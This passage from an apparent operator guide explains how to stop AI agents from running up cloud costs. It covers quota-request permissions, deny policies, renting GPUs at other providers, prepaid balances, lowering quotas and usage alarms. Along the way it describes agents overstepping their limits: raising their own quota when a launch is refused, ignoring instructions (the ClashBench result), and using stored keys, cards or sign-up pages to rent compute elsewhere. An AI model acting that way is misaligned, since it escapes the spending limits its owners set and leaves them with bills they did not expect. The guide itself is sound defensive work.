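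Filing quota requests is also tedious when an account uses many services and regions, and somebody has to follow up on each one. An agent can do this for hundreds of quotas. But most of the work is finding the right quota, choosing a value and checking the outcome, all of which an agent can do without permission to file. A person then only has to read the draft and send it.

Providers don't check whether the customer wanted the machines, and a person doesn't read every request. This weakens another argument for letting agents file quota requests, which is that the provider still reviews each request and so the agent isn't deciding anything.

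The argument from outages is the strongest of these, but it applies mainly to production services. When a quota blocks an agent from running an experiment, the experiment starts late. The owner of a production service can also ask for spare quota in advance, since unused quota costs nothing.

### The case against

An agent that can request more quota can raise the limit that is supposed to contain it. When a launch is refused for exceeding the quota, the agent may request an increase instead of stopping and reporting to its owner, who may not learn of the increase until the bill arrives.

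One option is to let a different agent request quota. The butler in the AWS skill could run under its own role, while the agent that creates machines has no access to quota requests. This is safer because a confused agent can't request more quota for itself. But the butler watches usage, which the other agent controls. If a runaway loop fills 85% of a quota, the butler may conclude that the workload is growing and request double the quota. The two agents would then behave much like automatic adjustment, with the same feedback loop. The business file could prevent this, but only if it specifies how much capacity the workload should need.

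An increase also remains in place after the task ends, when another agent may be using the account. It can be hard to undo on Azure, because Microsoft says its quota API doesn't support reductions.

Many customers may have unknowingly given agents permission to request more quota. On Google Cloud, the Owner and Editor roles both include permission to change quotas, so a customer who makes an agent an Editor just to let it create machines also lets it change quotas. Azure's Contributor role allows nearly every action except granting access to others. On AWS, an agent with full administrator access, like the one in the DN42 case, can also request more quota.

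Narrower roles can also include more than a customer expects. AWS tells customers who start Automatic Management from the command line to attach a policy called ServiceQuotasFullAccess, though its example only turns on notifications. If a customer attaches that policy to an agent's identity, the agent also gets full access to quota requests. Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Management and governance* shows that the Automation Contributor role, meant for managing automated tasks, can also create support tickets.

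A customer can remove these rights with a few lines of policy, but an operator who gives an agent full access to save time probably hasn't checked which quota permissions that access includes.

### Permissions to withhold

An agent can get more quota by filing a request, turning on automatic increases, or opening a support case. A customer who wants to prevent increases has to block all three.

| Provider | Filing requests | Automatic increases | Support cases |
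|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | `servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease`, `servicequotas:PutServiceQuotaIncreaseRequestIntoTemplate`, `servicequotas:AssociateServiceQuotaTemplate` | `servicequotas:StartAutoManagement`, `servicequotas:UpdateAutoManagement` | `servicequotas:CreateSupportCase`, `support:CreateCase`, `support:AddCommunicationToCase` |
| Google Cloud | `cloudquotas.quotas.update`, `cloudquotas.quotaPreferences.create`, `cloudquotas.quotaPreferences.update`, `serviceusage.quotas.update` | `cloudquotas.quotas.update` | `cloudsupport.techCases.create` |
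| Azure | `Microsoft.Quota/*/write`, `Microsoft.Capacity/resourceProviders/locations/serviceLimits/write` | – | `Microsoft.Support/*` |

#### AWS

AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Service Quotas* lists the `servicequotas` names. The two template permissions matter in organisations with many accounts because AWS uses the template to request increases for new accounts. An agent that can edit the template could raise the quotas of accounts that don't exist yet.

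Blocking an agent from opening support cases doesn't by itself stop it from requesting more quota. In a test published on the developer blog of Classmethod, a Japanese cloud company, AWS's own service role opened the support case after a quota increase request, so the identity that requests the increase may not need permission to open one.

This policy denies all the AWS actions in the table:

```json
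{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "NoQuotaIncreases",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease",
        "servicequotas:PutServiceQuotaIncreaseRequestIntoTemplate",
        "servicequotas:AssociateServiceQuotaTemplate",
        "servicequotas:StartAutoManagement",
        "servicequotas:UpdateAutoManagement",
        "servicequotas:CreateSupportCase",
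        "support:CreateCase",
        "support:AddCommunicationToCase"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The agent can still read quotas if another policy allows it. The denial applies even to an agent with full administrator access, but an agent that can edit policies could delete it. The customer can prevent that by applying the denial as a service control policy, which is set at the AWS organisation level and also restricts the account's administrators. If Automatic Management is already adjusting quotas in the account, the customer also has to switch it off, because AWS would otherwise keep filing requests on its own.

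A customer can write an AWS policy that lets the agent request increases only for certain quotas, identified by service, quota code and region. AWS has no policy condition that limits the requested value, so an agent allowed to request more ordinary vCPUs in Ohio can ask for 10 or 10,000.

#### Google Cloud

Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* includes a sample policy that blocks every MCP tool that isn't read-only. A customer can also limit the agent's login to a read-only scope on the quota server. Both restrictions apply only to the MCP connection, so an agent that can also run Google's command-line tool could file a quota request that way unless the customer withholds the underlying permissions in the table.

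According to Google Cloud, turning on the quota adjuster and making ordinary quota requests both require `cloudquotas.quotas.update`, so denying an agent that permission blocks both. The older Service Usage API needs its own denial. Google's guides spell that permission both as `serviceusage.quotas.update` and as `serviceusage.quota.update`, so customers may want to check that the denial works. Google's tool for filing requests has a `validateOnly` setting that checks a request without changing anything, which should make a safe test.

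#### Azure

Microsoft's *Azure permissions* lists Microsoft.Quota and Microsoft.Support among the permission groups that customers can use in custom roles. A customer can write a role for the agent that leaves both out. But Azure combines the permissions from all of an identity's roles, so a second role such as Contributor would still give the agent these rights.

Microsoft's built-in role for quota work, Quota Request Operator, lets an agent file quota requests and open support tickets. If Microsoft refuses a request, the agent could use a ticket to make its case to an engineer. For quota groups, Microsoft requires a separate role, GroupQuota Request Operator, on the management group. An agent that works in one subscription doesn't need that role.

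### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What stops a bad request | Delay for a good one | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | The agent can't prepare or send one | A person does all the work | Short tasks of a known size |
| Draft only | A person sends the request with their own credentials | Until somebody reads the draft | Most agents that create machines |
| File with human confirmation | A person says no, if the software really waits for an answer | Until somebody confirms | Agents that look after many quotas |
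| File under a fixed ceiling | The ceiling | None on the customer's side | Production services with changing demand |

AWS describes a similar progression for automating cost management. It begins with read-only analysis, moves to changes that a person approves, and ends with preset rules and "autonomy with boundaries". AWS advises customers to start with read-only tasks.

Barring the agent from requesting or approving more quota is the simplest arrangement to enforce, and it works well when the owner can estimate in advance how much capacity the task needs. If scanning a network takes one small machine, the agent has no good reason to ask for more.

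Letting an agent draft quota requests but not submit them keeps most of the convenience. With Jamison's Bedrock prompt, the model writes the command and the user runs it. Gruntwork's *Request AWS Quota Increase* documents a Terraform module that files AWS quota requests, so an agent could also propose a new value as a code change for a colleague to review. The team's deployment system would then file the request, and there would be a record of who approved it. The agent must not be able to approve its own code changes.

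Human confirmation is faster, but its reliability depends on who holds the credentials. If the agent holds them and is only instructed to ask first, it may file the request without asking, just as agents in ClashBench often ignored an instruction to leave existing processes alone. It's safer for separate software to hold the credentials and send the request only after a person clicks a button to approve it. Azure may sometimes force a similar check, since its quota API can refuse a request until the user has set up multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity.

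The person also needs to know what the request could cost. A manager is much more likely to ask why the agent needs the increase if the request says "Allow a second 8-GPU machine, at up to $3,418 a day" than if it says "Raise L-417A185B from 192 to 384", which describes the same change but looks like routine administration. The confirmation should also name the region and the task.

A fixed ceiling needs enforcement outside the agent. Google Cloud customers can set one for a whole organisation, because *Use custom organization policies* lists the requested value among the fields a rule can test. A rule that rejects only values above 40 would allow −1, which Google treats as unlimited, so the rule has to reject negative values too. Google Cloud warns that these policies don't cover changes made through the Service Usage API or some changes made in the console. AWS can't test the requested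 value, so the customer could put a small program between the agent and the API. The agent would have permission only to call the program, which would file requests up to the ceiling and reject any above it. AWS recommends testing this kind of automation in a non-production account with lower thresholds.

Letting an agent request quota up to a ceiling of 40 vCPUs has the same worst case as giving it a quota of 40 vCPUs. An owner willing to let the agent reach 40 could request 40 now and not let the agent file requests. That is simpler, and it avoids waiting for approval during a traffic spike. Letting the agent request increases up to a ceiling makes more sense when the provider won't grant the full amount until the account has used more of its current quota.

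## Can an agent rent GPUs elsewhere when a quota blocks it?

An agent can rent GPUs elsewhere if it has a login or a means of payment with another provider. A quota applies to one account at one provider. A new AWS account has a GPU quota of 0, but the default limit on Runpod is $80 an hour, enough for 18 H100 GPUs. An agent that holds only AWS credentials can't use Runpod, so the owner needs to know which other keys and payment cards the agent can reach.

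### GPU clouds and marketplaces

Specialised GPU clouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Runpod, mainly rent out machines for AI work. (Lambda is unrelated to AWS Lambda, the service for running functions.) Vast.ai is a marketplace where owners rent out their machines and set the prices.

The table compares the four providers. The account and billing details come from Runpod's *Billing overview*, Vast.ai's *Billing*, Lambda's *Managing billing* and *Billing*, and CoreWeave's guides to accounts and quotas. The H100 prices come from Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing*, Lambda's *AI cloud pricing*, CoreWeave's price list and, for Vast.ai, *Vast.ai GPU rental pricing* on the tracker site gpu-cost.pages.dev.

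| | Runpod | Vast.ai | Lambda | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Add credit, from $10 | Buy credit | Add a credit card | The sales team approves the organisation, then emails an invitation |
| Payment and identity checks | Any identity check that a cryptocurrency payment requires | None listed in its billing guide | $10 test charge; no debit or prepaid cards; certain countries only | Sales approval |
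| Default limit | $80 an hour for everything together | None listed in its billing guide | None listed in its billing guides | A quota for each machine type in each zone, with spot counted separately |
| Billing | Prepaid; organisations usually pay afterwards | Prepaid | Weekly invoice for the week before | Not stated in those guides |
| Control by software | API | Command line, SDK and API | API | Terraform and Kubernetes |
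| One H100 for an hour | $4.39, or from $2.69 on its Community Cloud | $1.93 (median, June 2026) | $4.29, or $3.99 in an 8-GPU machine | $8.07 in an 8-GPU machine |

CoreWeave would be the hardest of the four for an agent to join by itself, because its staff approve new customers. A 2024 version of CoreWeave's *Quickstart Guide* says this review can take up to three business days.

CoreWeave is also the only one of the four whose guides describe a quota like those of the big providers, and customers have to open a support ticket to raise it. When a request exceeds the quota, CoreWeave accepts the part that fits, whereas Google Cloud refuses the whole request. If a customer has room for three more machines and asks for five, CoreWeave queues three and drops the other two. Queued machines may have to wait for hardware, so when an agent's task ends, an organisation should check for queued machines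 as well as running ones.

Lambda lets customers start ordinary machines themselves, first come, first served. Its larger clusters require an approved reservation. The smallest reservation, 16 B200 GPUs for two weeks, costs about $53,000, and the customer has ten days to pay the invoice.

Prices have changed quickly. In July, Vast.ai's *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026) listed an H100 at $2.99 an hour on Runpod and $6.16 on CoreWeave. Runpod's price has since risen by 47% and CoreWeave's by 31%, so the June figure for Vast.ai is probably too low now. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 across 34 providers in mid-October. An agent could also find nothing to rent, since GPU clouds were short of hardware too. In September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* (2026)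 that supply had "gone to zero".

Moving elsewhere can even save money. Eight H100s cost $55.04 an hour on AWS and $31.92 on Lambda, 42% less. But the Lambda machines wouldn't appear on the AWS bill, so an owner who watches only AWS could miss them.

### What the agent would need

To rent GPUs from another provider, an agent needs an account it can use, a network connection to the provider and, if the account is new, permission to accept the provider's terms. The agent is unlikely to be stopped by not knowing how to use the service. For example, Nous Research's *Lambda Labs GPU Cloud* gives agents ready-made instructions for running jobs on Lambda.

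#### Credentials and payment

The easiest way for an agent to rent GPUs elsewhere is to use an API key that somebody has already stored. The agent then doesn't have to sign up, pass a card check or accept new terms, because a person did that when opening the account. Lambda's API can launch, terminate and restart machines, and the *Vast.ai Documentation* covers similar tools for renting GPUs. CoreWeave publishes a Terraform provider that manages clusters as code.

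People often leave such keys in configuration files, environment variables and shared secret stores. An AWS role with permission to read the company's secret store can therefore give an agent access to providers outside AWS. In the $14,000 Bedrock case, attackers took the agency's keys from one of its EC2 machines, and an agent working on that machine might have been able to read them too.

An agent without a stored key needs a way to pay. A company card would pass Lambda's payment check if the card issuer accepts the $10 test charge. The agent may also need a mailbox to confirm the new account, so an organisation should consider carefully before giving one agent a card, a browser and company email.

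When a launch fails, SkyPilot tries other clouds, but only those for which someone has given it credentials. An organisation can restrict it to certain clouds by removing its credentials for the others.

#### Network access and terms

An agent can't use a provider's API key if it can't reach the provider. A list of permitted internet destinations can block GPU clouds the agent has no reason to use. The list has to cover the machines the agent launches as well as the one it runs on, because the agent could use a new virtual machine with open internet access to contact Lambda or Vast.ai.

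Opening an account also means entering into a contract. CoreWeave's older sign-up form required the user to tick a box accepting its terms, which an agent with a browser could do without authority to sign for the company. An organisation should decide in advance whether an agent may accept terms, and should probably not allow it. The DN42 agent asked volunteers to help it register with their network, so an agent may well treat registration as just another step in its task.

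Withholding the card and blocking sign-up pages are more reliable than telling the agent not to accept terms.

### A prepaid balance compared with a quota

A quota limits how many machines can run at once, but it doesn't limit their total cost, as a prepaid balance does. If an owner puts $500 into a Runpod account, leaves automatic payments off, and lets an agent rent eight H100s for a total of $35.12 an hour, the money runs out after about 14 hours and Runpod stops the machines. With a quota of eight GPUs and no spending limit, the same machines could run for 30 days and cost $25,286.

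For a quota of Q GPUs, a price of p per GPU-hour and a prepaid balance of D, the most an agent can spend on GPUs in t hours is:

| Limit | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|
| Quota only | Q × p × t |
| Balance only | D |
| Both | The smaller of D and Q × p × t |

A prepaid balance doesn't limit how fast the agent spends. Runpod requires enough credit for one hour before it starts a machine, so an agent with $80 could start 18 H100s and use up the money in about an hour. Adding a small quota would make the same $80 last longer and give the owner more time to notice a mistake.

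Runpod has a third kind of limit, which by default caps spending at $80 an hour instead of capping the number of machines. Runpod offers clusters of up to 64 GPUs without a commitment, but 64 H100s would cost $306.56 an hour, nearly four times the default limit. The limit still allows spending of $1,920 a day, or $57,600 in 30 days, and Runpod raises it automatically as an account builds up history.

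Running out of credit can also destroy work. When the balance reaches zero, Runpod terminates any machine without a network volume (a separate disk that outlasts the machine), and the machine's data is lost. An owner who relies on a small balance should have the agent save its results somewhere else.

#### Automatic top-ups

With automatic top-ups, the starting balance no longer caps what an agent can spend. If the account starts with D dollars and the provider adds A dollars n times, the agent can spend up to D + n × A. Runpod charges the saved card at most once an hour, so an agent with a starting balance of $100 and top-ups of $50 could spend $36,100 in 30 days, although the owner may never see more than $100 in the account.

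If an agent spends more than $50 an hour, the hourly gap between payments means its balance eventually runs out and its machines stop. Runpod treats this as a problem for customers to avoid, but an owner trying to contain an agent may want it to happen.

Other companies allow much faster top-ups. Spheron, another GPU cloud, accepts up to $5,000 every five minutes, so an agent's machines could charge $60,000 an hour to a card. A monthly maximum on automatic recharges solves most of this problem. OpenAI's *How can I set up prepaid billing* describes one for its model API, where automatic recharging is on by default during setup. Manual purchases don't count towards that maximum, so the agent shouldn't be able to make them.

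On Vast.ai, GPU rental stops when the balance reaches zero, but disk charges continue, and the company periodically charges any saved card to cover the negative balance. If no card is saved, it destroys the machines and their data. An agent with access to the account's billing page could also lose the balance by transferring the credit to another user, and the customer can't reverse the transfer.

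#### Paying afterwards

An account billed after use has no prepaid balance to run out. On Lambda, an 8-GPU H100 machine can cost $5,363 in the week before an invoice arrives. The owner can track this spending better on the console's usage page than through promotional or refund credits, because Lambda updates the credit balance for recent use only at the end of the weekly billing cycle.

Companies may not have the protection of prepayment on Runpod either. Runpod usually bills organisation accounts after use, so they have no credit balance and can't use its low-balance emails. An organisation that wants a hard cap on spending should check which kind of account it has before giving an agent a key.

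### Controls that work across providers

| Control | Does it apply at another provider? | What an organisation should check |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | No | Quotas at every provider where the agent has a login |
| Cloud budget alert or spending cap | No, it covers one provider's charges | Bills and usage pages at the others |
| Cloud permissions | Only by keeping the agent away from stored keys | Whether the agent's role can read secret stores |
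| Payment limit | Yes, for anything paid with that card or account | Saved cards, automatic top-ups and monthly maximums |
| Credential scope | Yes, the agent can't use keys it doesn't have | Files, environment variables and machines the agent can read |
| Network rules | Yes, if they cover every machine the agent controls | Permitted destinations, including from new virtual machines |

A card limit works best with prepaid services such as Runpod, where the machines stop if the bank declines a top-up and the balance runs out. Lambda bills after use, so a customer whose payment is declined still owes the money. According to an older version of Lambda's billing guide, the company may suspend an account after four failed attempts to charge the card, and it eventually refers the debt for collection.

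Credential scope and network rules apply earlier, before the agent has rented anything, but they also have gaps. If a company lets an agent use Lambda for one project, the agent could use the same key and network route for another, and neither control limits how many machines it rents there.

If an agent needs a second provider, its owner can open a separate account for the task, prepay the expected cost and leave no card on file. A one-day job on eight H100s would cost about $843 on Runpod. Runpod doesn't refund unused credit, so it makes sense to deposit only slightly more than that.

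## How can quotas be set below the provider's default?

Google Cloud customers can lower many quotas themselves, and the change takes effect immediately. AWS customers have to ask Support, because the quota API accepts only increases. On Azure, customers with an Enterprise Agreement can move unused cores out of a subscription, while others need a support ticket.

An agent that runs tests in one region doesn't need 5 vCPUs in each of the others. An established account may also still have a quota that somebody raised for an old project. In *Resource quota limit decrease on a GCP project* (2018), a user with a Google Cloud quota of 2,500 CPUs asked about cutting it to 10 to restrict unauthorised use. Google's support staff replied that the user could do this on the same console page as an increase. AWS's *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* describes quotas as guardrails against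 accidentally creating more than a customer needs. A quota of 2,500 CPUs is too high to serve that purpose for somebody who needs 10.

### Google Cloud

In the Google Cloud console, a customer with the Quota Administrator role opens the Quotas & System Limits page, selects a quota, clicks Edit and enters a lower value. Google Cloud calls a value below the default a quota override, and sometimes calls setting one "capping usage". Some services don't allow overrides.

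The command line is quicker for a long list of quotas. This command, based on Google Cloud's *gcloud quotas preferences update*, lowers one regional CPU quota to 20:

```
gcloud quotas preferences update agent-cpus-us-central1 \
  --project=PROJECT_ID \
  --service=compute.googleapis.com \
  --quota-id=CPUS-per-project-region \
  --dimensions=region=us-central1 \
  --preferred-value=20 \
  --allow-missing \
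  --allow-high-percentage-quota-decrease \
  --validate-only
```

The last option makes Google check the request without changing anything, so the customer removes it to apply the new value. According to Google Cloud's *gcloud quotas preferences*, Google makes decreases immediately, but increases need approval.

Google runs two safety checks when a customer lowers a quota. One rejects a limit below current usage, and the other rejects a cut of more than 10%. Each check has its own override option, and the command above overrides the second. Without that option, lowering a quota from 100 vCPUs to 20 would take 17 requests, and a customer couldn't lower a quota of 9 at all, because removing even one vCPU is an 11% cut.

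A Google Cloud customer can lower a quota in every region with one request by leaving the region out of it. Google Cloud's *Implement common use cases* gives the example of cutting a quota for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, from 20 to 10 in each region. A customer could similarly set a CPU quota to 0 everywhere (−1 means unlimited) and then set it to 20 in the one region the agent uses.

The CPU quota in the command covers only the E2 and N1 machine families, so the customer has to repeat the change for the others. If the project has a global CPU quota, lowering it to 20 limits all the families it covers in all regions with one change. Setting "GPUs (all regions)" to 0 should block GPU machines in the same way.

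If the console doesn't list a quota, customers can still adjust it through the API or the command line, according to Google Cloud's *Known issues*. This matters for unused regions and machine families, which are easy to overlook.

Google's quota adjuster leaves manually capped quotas alone. But Google defines an override as a value below the default, so a customer who cuts an old quota from 2,500 to a value still above the default may not get that protection. It's safer to turn the adjuster off for the agent's project:

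```
gcloud quotas adjuster settings update \
  --project=PROJECT_ID --enablement=disabled
```

### AWS

The AWS console and API only accept a new quota value if it is greater than the current one. Classmethod's *I Tried Lowering the Overage Limit for Kiro (Enterprise Contract)* (2026) describes an attempt to cut a limit on extra charges for Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, from $420 to $200 per subscription. The API returned the message "You must provide a quota value greater than the current quota value". Classmethod then opened a support case, and AWS lowered the limit three days later.

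*Quotas*, AWS's guide to limits on its encryption-key service, also tells customers to open a support case to request a decrease. Neither example involves EC2, and there seems to be no published account of a customer lowering a vCPU quota. Support may well agree to lower one, but the customer shouldn't rely on the lower limit until the applied quota has changed.

Classmethod's support case listed the account, the quota's name and code, the region, the current and desired values, and the reason. It also included the API error, which shows Support that the customer can't make the change alone. For an agent confined to one of the 17 regions that AWS enables automatically, the customer would have to list 33 changes, covering the standard on-demand quota in the other 16 regions and the standard spot quota in all 17, plus any GPU quotas that somebody has raised.

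If Support refuses to lower a quota, the nearest substitute is a new account with low starting quotas and a policy that denies large machine types and unused regions. AWS policies can restrict machine types with the condition key `ec2:InstanceType` and regions with `aws:RequestedRegion`. They can't limit the number of machines, though, so an agent restricted to 4-vCPU machines in Virginia could still launch as many of them as the quota allows.

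A new account's quota may also start too low, and the customer can't always request a small increase. In *Account Verification issue with new accounts joined under existing AWS Organization*, a user needed one distribution in CloudFront, AWS's content-delivery service. The new account couldn't create any, and the request form rejected values below the default of 200. If the same rule applies to EC2, a customer who starts with 1 vCPU and needs 4 would have to request at least the default of 5.

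### Azure

Microsoft's quota API doesn't support reductions. In *Decrease regional vCPUs*, Anwar (2022) wanted to lower a regional quota back to 10 cores after raising it to 16. The accepted answer, from a volunteer moderator, was to open a support ticket, although the moderator thought this unnecessary because Azure charges only for what a customer uses. That advice is reasonable for someone who doesn't plan to use the extra cores, but an agent might use them by mistake.

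Enterprise Agreement customers can lower a subscription's quota without a support ticket by putting the subscription in a quota group and transferring its unused cores to the group. Microsoft checks each deployment against the subscription's own quota, so the agent can't use cores that stay in the group. To cut a D-series quota from 350 vCPUs to 20, the customer would transfer 330.

The customer can confirm the transfer by requesting a snapshot through the API. In an example from Microsoft's *Azure quota groups reference*, the snapshot for a subscription that has given up 10 cores shows a "shareable quota" of −10 and a new limit of 50. The lower limit remains if the customer later removes the subscription from the group.

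Each transfer covers one machine family in one region. After the D-series transfer, the agent could still launch machines from other families, up to the regional total. To prevent this, the customer has to move those cores too, or deny the other families with a policy. Only unused cores can move, so the cores in an agent's forgotten machines can't be transferred until somebody deletes the machines.

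Microsoft's two guides give different eligibility rules for quota groups. The main guide lists only Enterprise Agreement and internal subscriptions, while the reference also includes customers with a Microsoft Customer Agreement. For anyone else whose support request fails, the nearest substitute is a new pay-as-you-go subscription with a policy that denies unused regions and large machines.

### Sizing a quota for four test machines

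Suppose an agent runs tests on four machines with 4 vCPUs each. From time to time it replaces them with updated machines, starting each new one before it deletes the old one. If n is the number of machines, v the vCPUs in each and r the number it replaces at once, the quota Q should be:

Q = v × (n + r)

Replacing one machine at a time requires 4 × (4 + 1) = 20 vCPUs. That is 25% more than the 16 in normal use, within the 10–30% buffer that AWS recommends. A 10% buffer would give about 18 vCPUs, too few to fit the replacement machine. Replacing all four at once would require 32 vCPUs, so it makes sense to have the agent replace them one by one.

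The quotas for every other region, for spot machines and for every GPU family should be 0. The next table shows how much this could lower an agent's maximum spending on ordinary on-demand machines. It uses the m8g.xlarge price for AWS and the earlier assumption of $0.05 per vCPU-hour for Azure and Google Cloud.

| Account | vCPUs allowed before | Most per day before | Most per day with 20 vCPUs in one region |
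|---|---|---|---|
| New AWS account, 17 regions | 85 | $73 | $22 |
| AWS account with 1,152 vCPUs in each of 17 regions | 19,584 | $21,092 | $22 |
| Azure Enterprise Agreement, ten regions | 3,500 | $4,200 | $24 |
| Google Cloud project from the earlier example | 400 | $480 | $24 |

The established AWS account benefits most from a lower quota, because its old quota allows almost a thousand times as many vCPUs as the agent needs. In the new account, the customer has to raise the quota from 5 to 20 in the test region. If nobody blocks the other 16 regions, this increases the maximum daily spend from $73 to $90.

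A leftover GPU quota could matter more than all of this. If an old project left the account with a quota of 192 vCPUs for P-family instances, the agent could still start an 8-GPU B300 machine for $3,418 a day, about 160 times the cost of the five test machines.

The $22 figure also holds only if the agent chooses ordinary machines. Five d2.xlarge machines running SQL Server Enterprise would fit within the same 20 vCPUs and cost $285 a day. A quota can't rule them out. In *Update VM quotas with gcloud*, DjoDériaux was trying to forbid machines with more than 8 CPUs on Google Cloud, and a reply explained that a quota of 64 vCPUs allows either 32 two-core machines or 8 eight-core ones. The customer needs a policy to restrict machine types, and a separate one for licensed software.

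### What a tight quota can break

A quota that fits the agent's task may be too small for other work in the same account. AWS warns that automatic scaling can hit a quota during a surge in traffic. Suppose a production service runs on 30 vCPUs at night and 80 during the day, and somebody lowers the shared quota to 40 one evening to contain an agent. The next morning, the service can't scale up to the 80 vCPUs it needs. Google's check against current usage wouldn't catch this, because the new limit is above what the service was using that evening. Giving the agent its own account avoids the problem.

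Lowering a quota below current usage leaves no room even for small changes. In *Multiple service quotas suddenly and drastically reduced*, a Google Cloud customer describes the effects of a reduction they hadn't requested. Their quota for fast disks fell from 80 TB to 250 GB while they were using 521 GB, and they could no longer create new resources or scale existing ones. When they tried to request a higher quota, the console displayed a message about their usage history.

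Recovery can fail for the same reason. If a test machine hangs without shutting down, it still counts against the quota. With a quota of 20 vCPUs, the agent can start one replacement, but if two machines hang, it has to terminate one before replacing the second. On Azure, it has to delete the broken machine. Quotas of 0 in other regions also stop the agent from moving there during an outage. A test job can usually wait for the region to recover, but a production service may not be able to.

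These problems are more serious when the customer can't restore the old quota quickly. Google's console has a reset button for overrides, but going back to a value above the default may require a new request. An Azure customer can move cores back from the group without Microsoft's approval. AWS may take a couple of days to approve an increase, so a customer who asks Support for a low limit should be fairly sure of the number.

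The agent may still be able to spend money through services whose quotas nobody lowered. On Google Cloud, setting the virtual machine quotas to 0 doesn't change Vertex AI's quotas for training and running models on T4 GPUs, or the CPU quota for Cloud Run, a service for running containers. Azure's quota groups cover only compute infrastructure, so a customer can't use them to reduce a quota for App Service. Denying the agent access to services it doesn't need is simpler than finding and lowering every quota.

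Somebody may also raise the quota again without realising it was low on purpose. A colleague whose launch fails is likely to see a full quota as a fault to fix. On Google Cloud, raising the value to the default or higher removes the override, after the user ticks a checkbox that warns about this. The Google and AWS features that request increases automatically can also undo a reduction, and Google lists its own changes among the factors that determine a quota's current value. Recording the reason for the limit in the team's configuration files would help, as would denying the agent permission to change quotas.

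### Testing that the limit holds

The customer should start by reading the applied quota in each region. On AWS, the earlier command for reading the spot quota also reads the standard on-demand quota if the customer enters the code `L-1216C47A`. AWS has another command that lists past requests to change a quota, which can reveal whether somebody has tried to raise it:

```
aws service-quotas list-requested-service-quota-change-history-by-quota \
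  --region us-east-1 --quota-code L-1216C47A --service-code ec2
```

On Google Cloud, filtering the quota page by "Has override: True" lists the quotas that still have a cap. The Increase Requests tab shows requests made by people and by the adjuster.

A real launch is a better test, preferably with the agent's own credentials and before it starts work:

1. Launch five 4-vCPU machines in the permitted region. All five should start.
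2. Try a sixth. It should fail with a quota error.
3. Try one small machine in another region, one spot machine and one GPU machine. All three should fail.
4. Terminate everything that started, and check every region for leftovers.

If the limit holds and the five machines run for no more than a minute, the test costs less than two cents on AWS. EC2's dry-run option can't replace this test because it checks only whether the caller has permission to launch.

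A refused test launch shows that the quota works only if the error code is a quota error. An UnauthorizedOperation error means that a policy blocked the launch, so the quota may still be high. A capacity error doesn't show that the quota works either. The customer should repeat the test after any quota change and before giving the agent a new task.

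## Can quota alarms catch a runaway agent in time?

A quota alarm can reveal a runaway agent within minutes, whereas the cost of its machines may take a day to appear in billing data. But an alarm set at 80% of a high quota may never go off, and one that only sends an email does little good if the owner is asleep.

Quota utilisation is the share of a quota that an account is using:

utilisation = usage ÷ applied quota

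An agent running 12 vCPUs under an applied quota of 20 has a utilisation of 60%. Providers must count running machines to enforce quotas, so they can publish usage quickly. Cost data takes longer because the provider also has to process the usage records and price them.

### Setting an alarm

#### AWS

CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, collects quota usage every minute, according to AWS's *CloudWatch usage metrics* (2025). For EC2, the metric to use is `ResourceCount`, which AWS reports as the number of running vCPUs in each group of machine families. The customer selects it in the CloudWatch console and adds this expression:

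```
m1/SERVICE_QUOTA(m1)*100
```

Here `m1` is the usage metric, and the result is the percentage of the quota in use. In AWS's *Visualizing your service quotas and setting alarms*, the alarm goes off when this exceeds 80% and notifies an SNS topic, a channel that can pass the message to a person or a program.

An alarm that goes off only when usage is greater than 80% can miss a launch if the quota is small. A single m8g.xlarge uses 4 of a new account's 5 vCPUs, which is exactly 80%, so it wouldn't set off the alarm. A threshold of 75% would catch it.

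The customer needs an alarm for each region the agent can use. AWS's list of EC2 usage metrics has six classes, all for on-demand machines, and doesn't include the Trn family. A customer who allows spot or Trn machines should check that the console offers a metric for them.

In `NotifyOnly` mode, AWS's Automatic Management notifies customers when usage reaches 80% and 95% of a quota, so they don't have to set an alarm for each one. Monitoring can take up to 24 hours to begin, so customers who turn it on when they give an agent its credentials may get no notices on the first day.

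#### Google Cloud

Google Cloud's *Set up quota alerts and monitoring* describes a shortcut on the Quotas & System Limits page. The customer opens the menu next to a quota, selects "Create usage alert" and chooses where to send the notification. The shortcut works only for project-level quotas.

For more control, customers can write their own alert rules. Google Cloud's *Chart and monitor quota metrics* includes one that goes off when CPU usage passes 75% of the quota in any region. Another example in the guide waits until usage has been above the threshold for 24 hours, so it needs changing before it is used for an agent.

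Google Cloud samples usage every 60 seconds but the quota only once a day. If a customer cuts a quota from 2,500 vCPUs to 20, the alert may keep dividing usage by 2,500 until the next daily sample. An agent using 16 vCPUs would then appear to be using 0.6% of the quota instead of 80%.

#### Azure

On Azure, the customer chooses a compute quota on the Quotas page and sets the percentage of usage that triggers an alert. Microsoft's *Create alerts for quotas* gives 80% as the default and lists check intervals of 5, 10 or 15 minutes. One rule can cover several quotas and regions, including both the regional total and the machine families the agent might use.

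The alert rule runs under its own identity, which needs permission to read the subscription's usage. *Azure Quota Alerts (Preview)* (rmmartins, 2025) describes granting that permission as a separate step after creating the rule, so that step would be easy to forget.

### How late is each signal?

AWS doesn't give a total delay for a CloudWatch quota alarm. With a new reading every minute, an alarm that needs only one or two high readings should go off within about five minutes. Customers can choose slower settings. The example alarm in Barking Iguana's *How to Monitor Service Quotas Before They Bind* waits for two five-minute periods above 70%.

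Google's minute-by-minute sampling may be slower in practice. The Norwegian retailer Coop monitors about 300 Google Cloud projects, and its *Automating GCP quota monitoring across multiple projects* reports that data points arrived every 5 to 15 minutes, with gaps.

AWS's automatic notices take longer. AWS says they typically arrive within an hour of usage reaching a threshold, but detection took one to three hours in Wittig's test.

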